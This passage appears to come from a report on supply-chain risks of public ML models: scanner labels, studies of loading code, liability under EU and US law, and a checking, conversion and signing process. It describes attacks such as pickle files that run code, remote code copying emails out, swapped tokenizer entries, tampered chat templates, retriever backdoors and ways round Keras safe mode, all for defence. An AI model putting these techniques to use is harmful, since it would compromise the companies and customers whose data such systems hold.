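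A file that isn't needed to run the model can also trigger a warning about its repository. Protect AI labels *abyesses / finetuning-sentiment-model-5000-amazon_cm* "Unsafe" although its weights are in safetensors. The label may be due to training_args.bin, a file of training settings in the repository. In a similar repository on Hugging Face, *finetuning-sentiment-model*, the weights are marked "Safe" and the settings file, a pickle, is marked "Suspicious". A beginner who had followed an official tutorial got such a warning and asked for help in a forum thread, *This model has one file that has been marked as unsafe*. The settings file doesn't always cause a warning, since Protect AI labels *xshubhamx / distilbert-base-uncased* "Safe" although it has one too.

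Digregorio, Di Gennaro and colleagues (2025) deliberately triggered false alarms in *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models*. With Hugging Face's permission, they uploaded two harmless models for Keras, a neural network library. Each contained a Lambda layer, a component that can hold custom code but here did nothing. Protect AI's scanner rated both models "Suspicious" and JFrog's rated them "Unsafe". Hugging Face displays the most severe result, so users saw "Unsafe".

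The number of flagged models also depends on which warnings are counted. By April 2025, Protect AI had reported unsafe or suspicious findings in 51,700 models, about three times the 16,977 on Nguyen and colleagues' list. Some models on that list may be malicious, but the list as a whole is better understood as models worth inspecting more closely.

### What the code does with them

Nguyen and colleagues also studied how developers load flagged models. They took the Python files that weren't tests, which left 1,156 files from 817 code repositories, and converted each into a graph. The graph's links show where a value goes, which function receives it and which conditions control each step. The researchers replaced every flagged name with the same placeholder, and a program then searched for the most common structures around it, separately for each machine-learning library. The search produced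 809 patterns. After removing patterns that were part of larger ones, the researchers had 195, which they sorted into four groups:

| Pattern | What happens to the model's name | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Direct use | It goes straight into the call that downloads or loads the model | A Transformers call that also sets `trust_remote_code=True` |
| Local variable | The program stores it first and uses it a few lines later | A download that the program then opens with joblib, a loader based on pickle |
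| Developer's own function | It passes through a function written for the application | A function that downloads a YOLO model and opens it |
| Condition | An if-statement controls the download or the loading | A branch that loads a file with PyTorch's weights-only protection off |

None of the recurring patterns included code to check the model's origin, compare checksums or remove dangerous content. The if-statements dealt with practical matters, such as which model to load or whether the machine already had a copy.

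The patterns show only common habits. They would miss a handful of teams that checked their models carefully, because such code would be too rare to form a pattern. The researchers also simplified the graphs by deleting nearly all text values except the flagged names. This would have removed any commit hash written into a loading call, so the patterns can't show how many developers pinned a version.

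The researchers also compared each model's warning with how the code loaded the model. Of the 289 flagged models in these files, 237 had warnings about loading the model and 59 had warnings about running it. None had a backdoor warning. The researchers found 554 places where the code loaded a model in a way relevant to its warning, and judged 553 of them vulnerable.

Many of the 553 cases may be harmless with up-to-date libraries, because the figure includes code that leaves out a safety option. In 261 cases, the developer had either turned a safeguard off or not mentioned it. Another 272 used functions that the researchers considered to have no such safeguard, including a Transformers function called pipeline. But recent versions of PyTorch restrict pickle files by default, Transformers prefers safetensors, and Keras turns on its "safe mode" unless the developer turns it off.

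Digregorio and colleagues found that versions of Keras from 2023 still had more downloads than most newer releases. Download counts don't measure how many machines are vulnerable, but these suggest that many projects don't get the newest defaults.

In 48 other places, developers explicitly allowed remote code from a flagged model. This is stronger evidence of risky behaviour because they had to change the default, although some models won't load without that setting.

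### Whether developers ignored the warnings

Nguyen and colleagues write that vulnerable models remain widespread "despite public security advisories", but their data can't establish whether developers read the warnings and used the models anyway. Some developers may have added a model before Protect AI flagged it. The study also has no comparison group of unflagged models, so it doesn't show whether a warning makes people less likely to use a model.

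Much public code never runs in a business. The most referenced flagged model is a tiny one from Hugging Face's testing account. It has 976 references in 350 code repositories, mainly in automated software tests. Other references could come from coursework or abandoned experiments. Nguyen and colleagues present their counts as potential exposure, not as attacks.

A company may also check models outside its Python code. For example, it could inspect a model once, store it on an internal server and run it in a container without internet access. Its loading code might look the same as that of a company that had checked nothing.

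The study also misses uses in private company code and uses where a program assembles the model's name while running. It relied on a single scanner's warnings and on publishers' own records of their base models, so the true number of descendants is probably higher.

Even after these deductions, thousands of public projects still name flagged models. GitHub's Dependabot can warn projects that use an ordinary software package with a known security hole, but the researchers found no mature equivalent for models. A developer who started using distilbert-student in 2023 would have had to revisit its page or search Protect AI's database to learn about the warning. I think the lack of alerts explains the numbers better than recklessness does.

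### What integrators say they check

Surveys give some idea of what developers consider when choosing a model. *When Model Release Meets Model Reuse* (Ajibode, Ben Sghaier et al., 2026) reports a survey of 95 developers who use Hugging Face models in their GitHub projects and 50 people who publish models, all invited by email in April and May 2026.

Each person chose up to three main risks of reusing a model. Among the 95 users, 42.1% chose performance that falls short of the publisher's claims, 31.6% poor documentation, 23.2% licence violations and 18.9% security flaws in weights or code.

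The users most often verified a base model by checking information on the platform, such as its tags and model card (40.0%). Some relied on academic publications (34.7%) or the organisation's reputation (24.2%). Only 14.7% audited the model by hand or inspected its weights, and 11.6% did not verify it at all. A model card is weak evidence of origin because it can be copied, as happened with the fake Privacy Filter.

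When users learned of a flaw in a model, they tended to test how their application behaved instead of tracing which of their models came from the flawed one. Testing can reveal biased or wrong answers, but not that a file ran untrusted code while loading. Tracing is also hard, and only 31.4% of them had managed to trace a model's ancestry beyond its immediate parent.

Some answers support the idea that checks happen elsewhere. One user used poorly documented models only as baselines for experiments, not in production-like work. Another thought that a company's implementation and security teams should be able to audit a model regardless of what its publisher discloses.

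Only about 5% of the invited users and 7% of the publishers replied, and the survey reached only people with public email addresses. The 18.9% who chose security were 18 people, so even if the sample were random, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 12% to 28%. Respondents also described their own habits, and may have made them sound better than they are.

### How reassuring labels affect trust

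Digregorio and colleagues ran a smaller survey, mainly about the names of safety options. They recruited people through social media and direct contacts without mentioning that the study was about security. Of the 62 who took part, 53 had loaded or shared models, and nine of those were cybersecurity specialists. The 53 rated how comfortable they would be running four short programs, on a scale from 1 to 10:

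| Safety option | Average comfort, option off | Average comfort, option on | Worried about code execution, off | Worried about code execution, on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keras safe mode | 4.5 | 7.8 | 44 people | 8 people |
| PyTorch weights-only loading | 5.9 | 7.0 | 28 people | 13 people |

Participants saw each program with the option on and off, which may have drawn attention to it and exaggerated the difference. Someone who feels comfortable with a program also might not run it on a company server. Still, almost half the participants didn't mention code execution as a concern when PyTorch's protection was off, even though a pickle file can then run code.

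Keras safe mode had the larger effect on developers' comfort, but it wasn't secure enough to justify that much trust. The researchers found three ways a model file could run code with safe mode on. In one, Keras silently ignored the setting if the model was in an older file format. Google's security team at first declined to treat this as a flaw to fix and told the researchers not to rely on safe mode for that level of protection. The Keras developers later fixed it.

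In one study, 39 of 53 participants said they would feel more comfortable loading a model from a site with built-in scanners, such as Hugging Face. Of the five model-sharing sites in the study, which included Kaggle and PyTorch Hub, only Hugging Face documented any scanning. But when the researchers uploaded two working attacks in the format of Skops, a library that Hugging Face introduced for saving models securely, the site labelled both files "Safe" even though none of its scanners supported the format.

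## Who is responsible when a downloaded model causes harm

If a downloaded model leaks customer data, the company using it usually has to answer to the authorities and the customers, and usually bears most of the cost. Both the contracts and the law attach most of the consequences to the company's decision to run the model on that data, even if it did not train the model or write any of the faulty code.

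### What only the integrator decides

The dishwasher company chose the model, the revision and the loading settings, and it gave the embedding service the database password and internet access. Because of choices like these, the same malicious file could do no damage at one company and expose 200,000 cases at another. The Qwen team can't know whether people will run its embedding model on recipes or on medical records, and Hugging Face doesn't know which passwords are stored on the machine that requests the files.

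The argument for holding the integrator responsible is weaker when the integrator could not realistically have found the problem, such as a backdoor in the weights. Even then, the integrator decides whether an employee reads each draft before it goes out.

### What the licence and the registry's terms exclude

Qwen's embedding model is released under the Apache License 2.0, a standard licence that lets anyone use, change and redistribute a work for free. The notice in the Apache Software Foundation's *Apache License, Version 2.0* (2004) offers the work on an "AS IS" basis, without warranties of any kind. Section 7 makes the user "solely responsible for determining the appropriateness of using or redistributing the Work". Under section 8, contributors owe the user no damages "unless required by applicable law", for example for deliberate or grossly negligent acts. The licence therefore usually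 protects a publisher who made an honest mistake, but does not protect one who planted a password stealer. The Transformers library has the same licence, so the company has no stronger claim against its contributors.

The registry's own contract, Hugging Face's *Terms of Service* (2022), states that anything a user downloads "is at your own risk" and doesn't promise that content is secure or free of viruses. If Hugging Face is liable anyway, it owes at most what the customer paid in the previous 12 months, or $50 for a free service. The cap doesn't apply to fraud, gross negligence, recklessness or wilful misconduct. Users must sue in New York City within a year of the event. They also agree to cover Hugging Face's costs if somebody else makes a claim over their use of the site, unless the claim arises directly from such misconduct by Hugging Face.

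ConductAtlas, a service that tracks changes to online terms, had recorded no change to this document by 21 October 2026. Changes take effect 10 days after Hugging Face posts a new version, so Nvidia could alter the terms soon after completing its purchase.

The dishwasher company has an account and an access token, so it would struggle to argue that it never agreed to these clauses. A company whose server downloads public files without an account has a better argument, because courts sometimes refuse to enforce terms that a user had no real chance to notice. The clauses reduce what the dishwasher company can recover from the people who supplied the model, but Ms Okafor has signed neither document, so her claim against the company is unaffected.

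### Data protection in the EU

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) divides responsibility between controllers and processors. A controller decides why and how to use personal data, and a processor handles the data on the controller's behalf. The dishwasher company is the controller of its customers' emails.

Article 32 of the GDPR requires both controllers and processors to have security appropriate to the risk, considering the state of the art and the cost, and to test it regularly. A data protection authority would judge whether the company's choices were reasonable for the data involved, because the article doesn't mention models or list approved measures. After the attacks of 2026, a company would find it hard to defend running Python files from an unknown account in a process that holds the database password.

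A controller may use only processors that offer sufficient guarantees, and Article 28 requires a contract with each one. Whether a model's publisher is a processor depends on whether it handles the data:

| Arrangement | Publisher's role under the GDPR |
|---|---|
| The company downloads the model and runs it on its own servers | None, because the publisher never handles the emails |
| The company runs the downloaded model on rented cloud servers | None, but the cloud provider is a processor |
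| The company sends the emails to a service that the publisher hosts | Processor, if it uses them only on the company's instructions |
| The publisher also uses those emails to improve its own models for its own purposes | Controller for that use |
| Hidden code in the download sends the emails to the publisher | Controller, and almost certainly acting unlawfully |

Running a model in-house protects privacy by keeping the emails away from other companies. But it also means that the publisher has no contract with the company and no duty to let the company audit it or to report security problems. The GDPR's introduction only suggests that authorities encourage software producers to keep data protection in mind.

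After a personal data breach, the controller must notify the authority within 72 hours of becoming aware of it, unless the breach is unlikely to put anyone's rights at risk. If the risk to people is high, the controller must generally tell them too, without undue delay. A processor must tell the controller about a breach without undue delay.

The first deadline is still 72 hours in December 2026, but it may change. A European Commission proposal would extend it to 96 hours and require a report only when the risk is high (Taylor Wessing, 2025). On 21 October 2026, the Council of the EU announced that the member states had agreed their negotiating position on the wider package (*Digital rulebook*). Talks with the European Parliament were due to follow (White, *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*, 22 October 2026).

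### The Cyber Resilience Act

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act, *Regulation (EU) 2024/2847* (2024), also regulates the security of hardware and software that is supplied commercially in the EU and can connect to a device or network. A company that sells such a product under its own name is the manufacturer, even if most of the code came from elsewhere.

Article 13 of the EU Cyber Resilience Act requires manufacturers to exercise due diligence when they use other people's components in their products, including free open-source ones. A manufacturer that finds a vulnerability in a component must report it to the component's maintainer, fix the problem in its own product and share any fix it has written. The Act's introduction suggests checking a component by looking for a CE mark (the manufacturer's declaration that a product meets EU rules), reviewing its history of security updates, searching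 public vulnerability databases or running extra tests.

The first three checks, which look for a CE mark, security updates and known vulnerabilities, don't work well for models. Free models will rarely have a CE mark, because publishers who don't make money from them have no duty to obtain one. Most updates to a model's repository have nothing to do with security. Vulnerability databases cover flaws in libraries such as Transformers, but generally not malicious repositories that imitate another publisher's name. They can also be late to list library flaws, as with the config.json flaw in Transformers. The remaining check is testing, which takes the most work.

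Most of the Act applies from 11 December 2027, but the reporting duties began on 11 September 2026 and, according to Jones Day (2026), cover products that were already on the market. A manufacturer that learns attackers are exploiting a vulnerability in its product must warn the national cybersecurity response team and ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, within 24 hours. It must send details within 72 hours and a final report within 14 days after a fix or workaround becomes available. For a severe incident, the first two deadlines are the same, but the final report is due a month after the second notification. An incident counts as severe if, for example, it could put malicious code into the product or a user's systems. The manufacturer must also inform affected users.

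The dishwasher company's email system is probably outside the Act, because the company uses it internally and doesn't supply it to anyone. Orrick's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026) summarises non-binding guidance that the European Commission adopted on 27 July. Under this guidance, software that a company runs remotely for its users is usually outside the Act, and internal systems such as customer-management software don't count as the remote part of a product.

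The answer would change if the company sold the drafting program to other retailers to install on their own machines. It would also change if the company used the same models to diagnose faults through the app that controls its dishwashers, because the server behind such an app is part of the product. If the company offered email drafting only as an online service, the Cyber Resilience Act would normally not apply, but NIS2, an EU directive on network security, could apply to a medium-sized or larger cloud provider.

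### What the Act asks of publishers and registries

The Act's rules for manufacturers don't apply to people who publish open-source software without making money from it. Hosting software in an open repository doesn't by itself count as putting it on the market, so a registry doesn't become a distributor just by storing models.

The Act has a category called open-source stewards for organisations that support open-source software over a long period. According to the European Commission, their duties include having a cybersecurity policy, cooperating with authorities and reporting vulnerabilities that attackers are exploiting. Authorities can't fine stewards for breaking these rules. Hugging Face seems to be at least a steward of Transformers, and it could count as a manufacturer if regulators decided that it uses the free library to make money from its other services.

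A steward has to be a legal entity such as a company or foundation, so an individual who uploads a converted model can't be one. heise online's *Cyber Resilience Act* reports that a working group believes most open-source projects have no steward. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy complains that the Commission's guidance doesn't exempt organisations that give a project only incidental support.

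It's also unclear how well the open-source rules fit weights. The Act defines open-source software by its openly shared source code, but weights have no source code in the usual sense, and most publishers don't release the training data. According to Orrick, software doesn't qualify if its publisher shares the source code only on a restricted or conditional basis. A model that people can download only after the publisher approves their request might therefore not qualify, even with an open licence.

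### Liability for defective products

The EU's new Product Liability Directive, Directive (EU) 2024/2853, lets an injured person claim compensation from a manufacturer without proving carelessness. It applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, which is also the deadline for member states to write it into national law. Older products remain under the 1985 directive.

Under the EU's 2024 Product Liability Directive, software counts as a product, even when customers use it online, and it can also be a component of another product. If a defective component makes a product defective, the injured person can generally claim against the makers of both. However, the directive exempts free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. If a manufacturer builds that software into a commercial product, the manufacturer can be liable for a defect in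 the software, but the software's developer can't. The manufacturer also can't use a contract to exclude its liability to the injured person.

Suppose a dishwasher company put a public language model in its app, and an altered chat template led the app to tell a customer to open a panel with the power on. If the customer got an electric shock, the company could be liable for the injury even if it had checked the model carefully. It could also be liable for harm caused by a lack of security updates.

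The directive is much less useful after a data leak. It covers death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to private property and the loss or corruption of private data. A privacy violation alone isn't enough, so leaked emails fall mainly under the GDPR. Only natural persons can claim under the directive, so the dishwasher company can't use it to recover its own losses from a publisher.

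### The AI Act

Most of the EU's AI Act doesn't affect a system that drafts emails about dishwashers, because that isn't a high-risk use. But if the company's personnel department used the same embedding model to rank job applicants, the system would generally be high-risk. Since the company built that system for its own use, it would be the provider and have the main duties under the Act. These include protecting the system, where appropriate, against attacks that manipulate its training data or pre-trained components.

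Article 25 of the EU AI Act, as adopted in 2024, requires the provider of a high-risk system to have a written agreement with each component supplier, setting out what information and technical help the supplier will give. Suppliers who publish components under a free and open-source licence are exempt, unless the component is a general-purpose AI model. Makers of general-purpose models normally have to give integrators documentation, but Article 53 exempts most openly licensed models whose weights and architecture are public. It doesn't exempt the most powerful models, those with "systemic risk". The Act also excludes many complete AI systems released under open licences, but not those that are high-risk or come under its prohibitions or transparency rules.

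These exemptions protect people who share their work, but they leave integrators with less information. A company that buys a model for a high-risk system can demand documentation, while one that downloads an embedding model for the same purpose may have to rely on the model card. The Act's introduction encourages but doesn't require publishers to write model cards.

*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* amended the AI Act in July 2026. The rules for high-risk uses such as recruitment now apply from 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026, and those for AI in regulated products from 2 August 2028. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* explains that lawmakers separated these changes from the GDPR proposals so the delay would take effect before the August 2026 deadline.

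### The United States

The United States has no general federal equivalent of the GDPR. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) uses its power against unfair and deceptive business practices to pursue companies with poor data security. Health care and finance have their own federal rules, and every state has a law on notifying people of data breaches.

When free software has a flaw, responsibility can fall on the company using it. In 2017, attackers entered the systems of the credit agency Equifax through a known flaw in Apache Struts, an open-source tool for building websites, because Equifax had failed to install the fix. They took data on about 147 million people. In 2019, Equifax agreed to pay at least $575 million to settle with the FTC, another federal agency and the states. The settlement didn't require the foundation that publishes Struts to pay anything. In 2022, after a serious flaw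 was found in Log4j, another open-source tool, the FTC warned that it would pursue companies that failed to take reasonable steps against such known vulnerabilities.

Both warnings to integrators concerned known flaws with a fix available. What counts as reasonable is less clear when nobody has yet discovered that a model is malicious, but federal guidance gives some idea. In 2024, the National Security Agency and its partners advised organisations to inspect imported models in a secure development area before running them on the company network. The same year, the National Institute of Standards and Technology published secure development practices for AI, which also cover companies that acquire models. Private companies generally don't have to follow this guidance, but a regulator or court could use it as evidence of what a careful company would have done.

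US state breach laws differ in their deadlines and the data they cover. Many focus on data such as Social Security numbers, bank details and account passwords. A leak of names, addresses and complaints about dishwashers might not require notification in some states, although it would usually count as a personal data breach in the EU.

### If the dishwasher company's emails leak

Suppose an EU-based company replaced its embedding model with a fine-tuned version from a little-known account. The new model needed remote code, so a developer set the `trust_remote_code` flag. The Python file that loads the model also copied customer emails to an outside server. At 9 a.m. on a Monday, an engineer confirms that emails have left the company.

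The company now has until 9 a.m. on Thursday to notify its data protection authority. It doesn't need to know everything by then, since the GDPR allows it to supply information in stages. The other possible notifications depend on the circumstances:

| Who notifies | Whom | When | Does it apply here? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The company | Data protection authority | Within 72 hours | Yes, unless a risk to customers is unlikely |
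| The company | Affected customers | Without undue delay | Yes, if the risk to them is high |
| A cloud provider acting as processor | The company | Without undue delay | Only if the company runs the model there and the provider discovers the breach |
| The company, as a manufacturer | National response team, ENISA and affected users | First warning to the authorities within 24 hours | Only if it supplies the system as a product |
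| The model's publisher | Data protection authority | Within 72 hours | Not for an honest publisher that never handled the emails |

The risk to some customers could well be high. A criminal who knew that Ms Okafor's dishwasher showed the code E4 could phone her, quote her order number and offer a refund in exchange for her card details.

The company should report the repository to Hugging Face even if it has no specific legal duty to do so. Under the EU's Digital Services Act, a host generally isn't liable for users' illegal material until it knows about it, and then it must act quickly to keep that protection. A clear report helps other users and makes it harder for Hugging Face to argue later that it didn't know.

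The company pays for its own investigation and for contacting its customers. If its security was inadequate, the authority could fine it up to €10 million or 2% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, for breaking Article 32. Customers can also claim compensation. In a December 2023 ruling on a hacked Bulgarian tax agency, the EU's Court of Justice held that fear of misuse can count as damage. It also held that a successful attack doesn't prove security was inadequate, but that the controller has to prove it was adequate. The dishwasher company would need to show why it trusted the account and why the embedding service could reach the internet.

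It might then try to recover its losses from somebody else:

| Claim against | Main difficulty |
|---|---|
| The person who wrote the malicious code | Probably anonymous, and possibly in another country |
| An honest publisher whose account the attacker had stolen | The licence excludes most claims, and the company might have to prove carelessness |
| The library's authors | The same kind of licence, and the developer had allowed the code to run |
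| Hugging Face | A $50 limit for a free account, unless the company can prove gross negligence or worse |
| A contractor that chose and installed the model | Depends on the contract, but often the most promising claim |

Cyber insurance might pay part of the cost, depending on the policy. If a hosting provider had leaked the emails instead, the company would have had a contract to rely on, and the GDPR would have let it recover the provider's share of any compensation it had paid to customers. A company gives up both protections when it downloads a free model and runs it itself.

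### Whether registries and library authors should do more

The strongest objection to this distribution is economic. The legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued in 1970 that the cost of accidents should fall on whoever can avoid them most cheaply, and for many model risks that isn't the integrator. A safer default in PyTorch or a daily scan of Google's model catalogue protects many companies at once. Without such measures, each integrator has to find the same problem separately, and public code shows little sign that they look for it.

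Registries and library authors also influence choices that are supposedly the integrator's. Library authors write error messages telling developers to set `trust_remote_code=True`, and registries put "Safe" labels on files in formats that no scanner supports.

Hugging Face and LM Studio have answered that users must do the final check, and there are good reasons for this. A registry can't tell whether a Python file will run in an isolated test or beside a customer database, and it can't reliably find backdoors in weights. If it had to pay for every harmful file, it would probably block unknown publishers, most of whom are honest. Volunteers who give away a library earn nothing from it to pay claims with, and many would stop publishing if they were liable.

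EU lawmakers accepted much of this reasoning when they exempted unpaid developers and ruled out fines for stewards. The reasoning is weaker when applied to a company as valuable as Hugging Face, and it is a better argument against unlimited liability than against a few specific duties. The registry could take on three such duties without judging the behaviour of every model. Only the registry can stop strangers from registering abandoned account names. It could also warn logged-in users who downloaded a repository that later turned out to be malicious, and label unscanned files "not scanned".

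Library authors could reasonably have a duty to make the safe setting the default and to announce security fixes clearly. In the config.json case, a clear announcement would have helped integrators more than a right to sue.

Neither group can take over the decisions about data and access. In the leak above, a better warning from Hugging Face might have stopped the developer from choosing the model. But nobody at Hugging Face could have known that the embedding service had the password to 200,000 customer cases, or taken that password away.

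## How an integrator can check, contain and replace a model

The emails in that example would not have left the company if the embedding service had been cut off from the internet. This kind of containment works even when nobody has noticed that a model is malicious. It works best alongside an intake process, a fixed series of checks that every model must pass before it handles customer data.

### Requesting and downloading a model

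Suppose the dishwasher company wants to try another embedding model, the imaginary example-lab/appliance-embedder. Its publisher trained Qwen3-Embedding-0.6B further on repair manuals and released the weights only as a pickle file.

A developer starts with a written request that includes the full repository name, a link to it from the publisher's website, the base model, the licence and the data the model would process. The developer also states whether the model needs remote code. If it does, the company looks for another model or has somebody read the code. The developer should explain why the current model isn't good enough, since every additional model needs checks and updates.

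An engineer then downloads one exact commit to a temporary virtual machine that has no company passwords or customer data and can reach only the registry. The engineer skips files the product doesn't need, such as a pickle file of training settings, and disconnects the machine before opening any files. Leaving the registry reachable would be risky, because the fake Llama model that ThreatRoundup described sent stolen passwords to a Hugging Face repository.

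Next, the engineer computes a hash of every file and saves the list:

```text
example-lab/appliance-embedder, commit 5e18...
2c9a...  config.json
71f0...  tokenizer.json
d46b...  modules.json
08e3...  pytorch_model.bin
```

The company can use this list to check at any time that its files haven't changed since it downloaded them. But as Nesbitt (2026) explains in *Signing is for the bad days*, a recorded hash can't show whether they were the right files to begin with.

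### Scanning and conversion

The engineer now scans the files. Scanning is quick and catches recycled malware, but scanners miss so much that a clean result only means the model may go on to the next step. For a GGUF file, the scan should also cover the chat template and any data after the last tensor. According to Düzgün, gguf-radar can rebuild such a file without the hidden data and leave the weights unchanged.

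The appliance model's weights are in a pickle file, so the engineer converts them to safetensors on the same disconnected machine. A short program loads the pickle with an up-to-date version of PyTorch in weights-only mode and saves the tensors in the new format. If the file fails to load in this mode, the company rejects the model. After the conversion, the engineer copies out the safetensors file and the small text files, then deletes the machine, including the pickle.

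If the pickle ran code during conversion, that code could have altered the weights, but it couldn't have put a function call into the safetensors file. The new file has a different hash, so the company records both hashes and the version of the conversion program.

### Comparing the files with the original publisher's

Fine-tuning an embedding model rarely requires a new vocabulary, so the engineer compares tokenizer.json with the file in Qwen's own repository, also at a fixed commit. Comparing the entries is better than comparing the raw bytes, because different library versions can save the same vocabulary with different spacing. The engineer also compares the stored query prompt, the maximum text length and the pooling settings. Somebody has to explain every difference before the model moves to the next stage.

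To check a tokeniser for tampering, an engineer has to compare the numbers it produces with those from Qwen's tokeniser. Turning text into numbers and back again can miss the tampering. If an attacker has swapped the numbers for "deny" and "allow", the tokeniser uses the same altered list in both directions, so "deny" still comes back as "deny".

An embedding model doesn't need a chat template, so the engineer can delete the template. For the drafting model, the engineer compares the template line by line with the original trainer's. If the company downloads directly from the original trainer, it has no more authoritative copy to check against, but it can still compare the new version with the last one it approved and read any changes.

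### Behavioural tests

Staff at the dishwasher company have already matched thousands of emails to useful past cases, which gives the company good test material. It could take 500 of these emails and measure how often the search finds the right case:

recall@50 = (emails whose right case is among the top 50) / 500

The company should set the pass mark before running the test. Suppose the current model finds the right case for 460 emails (92%) and the new one for 470 (94%). Each figure has a margin of error of a little over two percentage points, so the test doesn't clearly show that the new model is better. It would reveal a large drop in accuracy, though. Engineers can learn more by reading the emails on which the two models disagree.

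An average can hide specific problems, so the company should also test pairs of complaints that the search must keep apart, such as "leaking" and "noisy". The test should also include misspelt and hurried emails, because some backdoors respond to grammar errors. Finally, the engineer saves the vectors for 20 fixed sentences. After each deployment, the service computes them again, and the cosine similarity between each old vector and its new version should be almost exactly 1. A lower value can indicate a wrong model version, a missing query instruction or a changed pooling step.

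Testing a model on a random sample of inputs is a poor way to find a backdoor with an unknown trigger. If the trigger occurs in one email in 10,000, a random sample of 500 emails has about a 5% chance of containing it.

*Artificial intelligence and machine learning Supply chain risks and mitigations*, from New Zealand's NCSC and seven other national cybersecurity agencies, recommends repeating performance tests throughout a model's life. It also warns that the comparison data needs protection, because a test against tampered data is worthless. It suggests fine-tuning or pruning a model (removing some of its weights) to disrupt malicious changes. This advice looks too optimistic for backdoors, because the one in Xu and colleagues' retriever held up well under further training.

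### Approval and the private mirror

Someone other than the developer who requested the model approves it. The approval covers one version and one use, so approval for searching customer emails doesn't extend to ranking job applicants. The agencies' guidance likewise recommends keeping a register of the specific versions that an organisation has verified, tested and approved.

The company stores the approved files in a private mirror, which its production servers use instead of Hugging Face. Only the intake process can add files to the mirror, and the servers can only read them. The mirror also keeps the model available if the publisher deletes the repository. Some mirror products can automatically fetch missing models from the public registry. The company needs to turn this off, because otherwise a developer could bypass every check by entering the name of a model that isn't in the mirror.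 Mirror software can also have vulnerabilities, so it needs security updates.

When a service starts, it compares the files from the mirror with the approved hashes before loading them. The company shouldn't assume that its download software does this. In *Package managers have an integrity problem*, Ryan (2026) tested whether 25 popular package managers would detect malicious code inserted by a compromised repository. Fewer than half used lockfiles (records of exact versions) that checked for tampering by default, and only two verified every package they downloaded. The study tested tools for software packages, not models, but a model mirror presents the same problem.

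### What a signature proves

The hash list protects the files from the moment the company downloads them. A signature extends that protection back to the moment the publisher signed them, so it would also reveal a change somebody made on the registry before the download.

CoSAI's *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), from an industry group called the Coalition for Secure AI, recommends signing all of a model's files together. The publisher computes a hash *H*(*Fᵢ*) for each file *Fᵢ* and puts the file names and hashes into a list called a manifest, *M*. The publisher then signs the list with a private key:

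*S* = Sign(private key, *M*)

The integrator uses the signer's public key to check that the signature matches the manifest, then hashes the downloaded files and compares the results with the hashes in the manifest. If someone changes a file, its hash no longer matches, and if they also change the manifest to fit the altered file, the signature check fails.

*An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes a model-signing format from the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF). One OMS signature can cover the weights, settings and tokeniser, and it sits in a separate file, so the publisher doesn't have to change the model's format. Signing only the weights would leave the other files unprotected. *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026) describes an attack through templates and other unsigned files.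 A signature over the whole bundle would prevent this attack if the integrator checked it when running the model.

A publisher can sign a model with an ordinary long-lived key or with a service called Sigstore. With Sigstore, the publisher logs in with an existing account, receives a certificate that is valid for a few minutes, signs the model and records the event in a public log. There is no long-lived key to steal, and the publisher can watch the log for signatures it didn't make. Signing is fast for most models. Hashing and signing the roughly 30 GB of files for Llama 3.1 8B takes about 1.5 seconds on a large server, but the 405-billion-parameter version takes about 32 minutes.

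The integrator also has to specify whose signature it will accept. The owner of Open-OSS/privacy-filter could have validly signed the fake Privacy Filter under its own name. IBM's instructions for checking its Granite models therefore specify both the signer's email address and the login service that must have confirmed it. CoSAI advises checking a signature straight after download and again just before loading the model, because somebody could change the files in between.

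### Why a signed model can still be harmful

A valid signature shows who signed a model's files and that the files haven't changed since, but they may still be unsafe. A publisher can sign a model without knowing that its training data contained a backdoor, and an attacker inside the publisher's systems can get malicious files signed. In 2020, SolarWinds signed and distributed updates to its network software after attackers had inserted malware into the build process.

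In December 2024, attackers released malicious versions of the software package from Ultralytics, the company behind the YOLO models. Nesbitt (2026), in *Signing and Attestations Across Package Registries*, reports that the first malicious versions came from the company's normal release process and had valid attestations, which are signed statements about where a file came from. The attackers uploaded later versions with a stolen token, and these had no attestations. The attestations didn't stop the attack, but investigators used this difference to work out how each version had been published.

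The original publisher's signature also doesn't cover conversions made by other people. A company may verify the original weights of a language model and then run a GGUF version from an unrelated account. The person who made that version can sign it, but their signature doesn't prove that the file was converted from the original weights.

*What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (Liu and Tsai, 2026) examined whether outsiders could check such conversions by reproducing the file exactly. The study covered the 200 most downloaded GGUF repositories on Hugging Face in August 2026, except for two that had no GGUF weights. None of the other 198 provided enough information to do this. GGUF has no field for the build environment (the compiler, processor type and related settings), and no model card described it in full. Only 19 cards gave the version of llama.cpp, the program that performs the conversion.

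The 0 out of 198 result measures what publishers disclose, and an outsider can sometimes work out the rest. Liu and Tsai tried to rebuild files from four repositories with better records. Using only the information on the model cards, they reproduced none of the files in a popular 4-bit format. Once they added a missing compiler setting and, for some models, the exact precision used for each part, they reproduced seven of eight files exactly on x86 processors, the usual kind in PCs and servers.

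The dishwasher company can avoid this problem by downloading the original trainer's weights, checking any signature and making its own GGUF file. That takes some computing time but removes an unknown account from the supply chain.

### How many publishers sign their models

A few large publishers have started signing models:

| Publisher or site | Use of signing |
|---|---|
| NVIDIA's NGC catalogue | All models published by NVIDIA since March 2025 |
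| IBM | Granite models, as an experimental feature |
| Red Hat | Its collection of validated models |
| Kaggle | A 2025 prototype that signs models automatically during upload |

The first entry comes from NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models*. NVIDIA's instructions tell users to download the certificate for checking signatures from the NGC site, which also hosts the model. An integrator should keep and reuse that certificate, since an intruder who controlled the site could replace both files. For Kaggle, OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025) describes an experiment, while HiddenLayer, which helped develop OMS, says Kaggle is "actively adopting" the standard.

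Hugging Face has long let publishers sign their commits with their own keys, but studies from 2023 and 2024 found that fewer than 2% of models used this feature. No one seems to have published a count of OMS signatures on the site. For now, an integrator that accepted only signed models would have to reject most models on Hugging Face, probably including many from reputable publishers. It makes more sense to check a signature where one exists and treat a missing signature as normal unless that publisher usually signs.

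### Bills of materials

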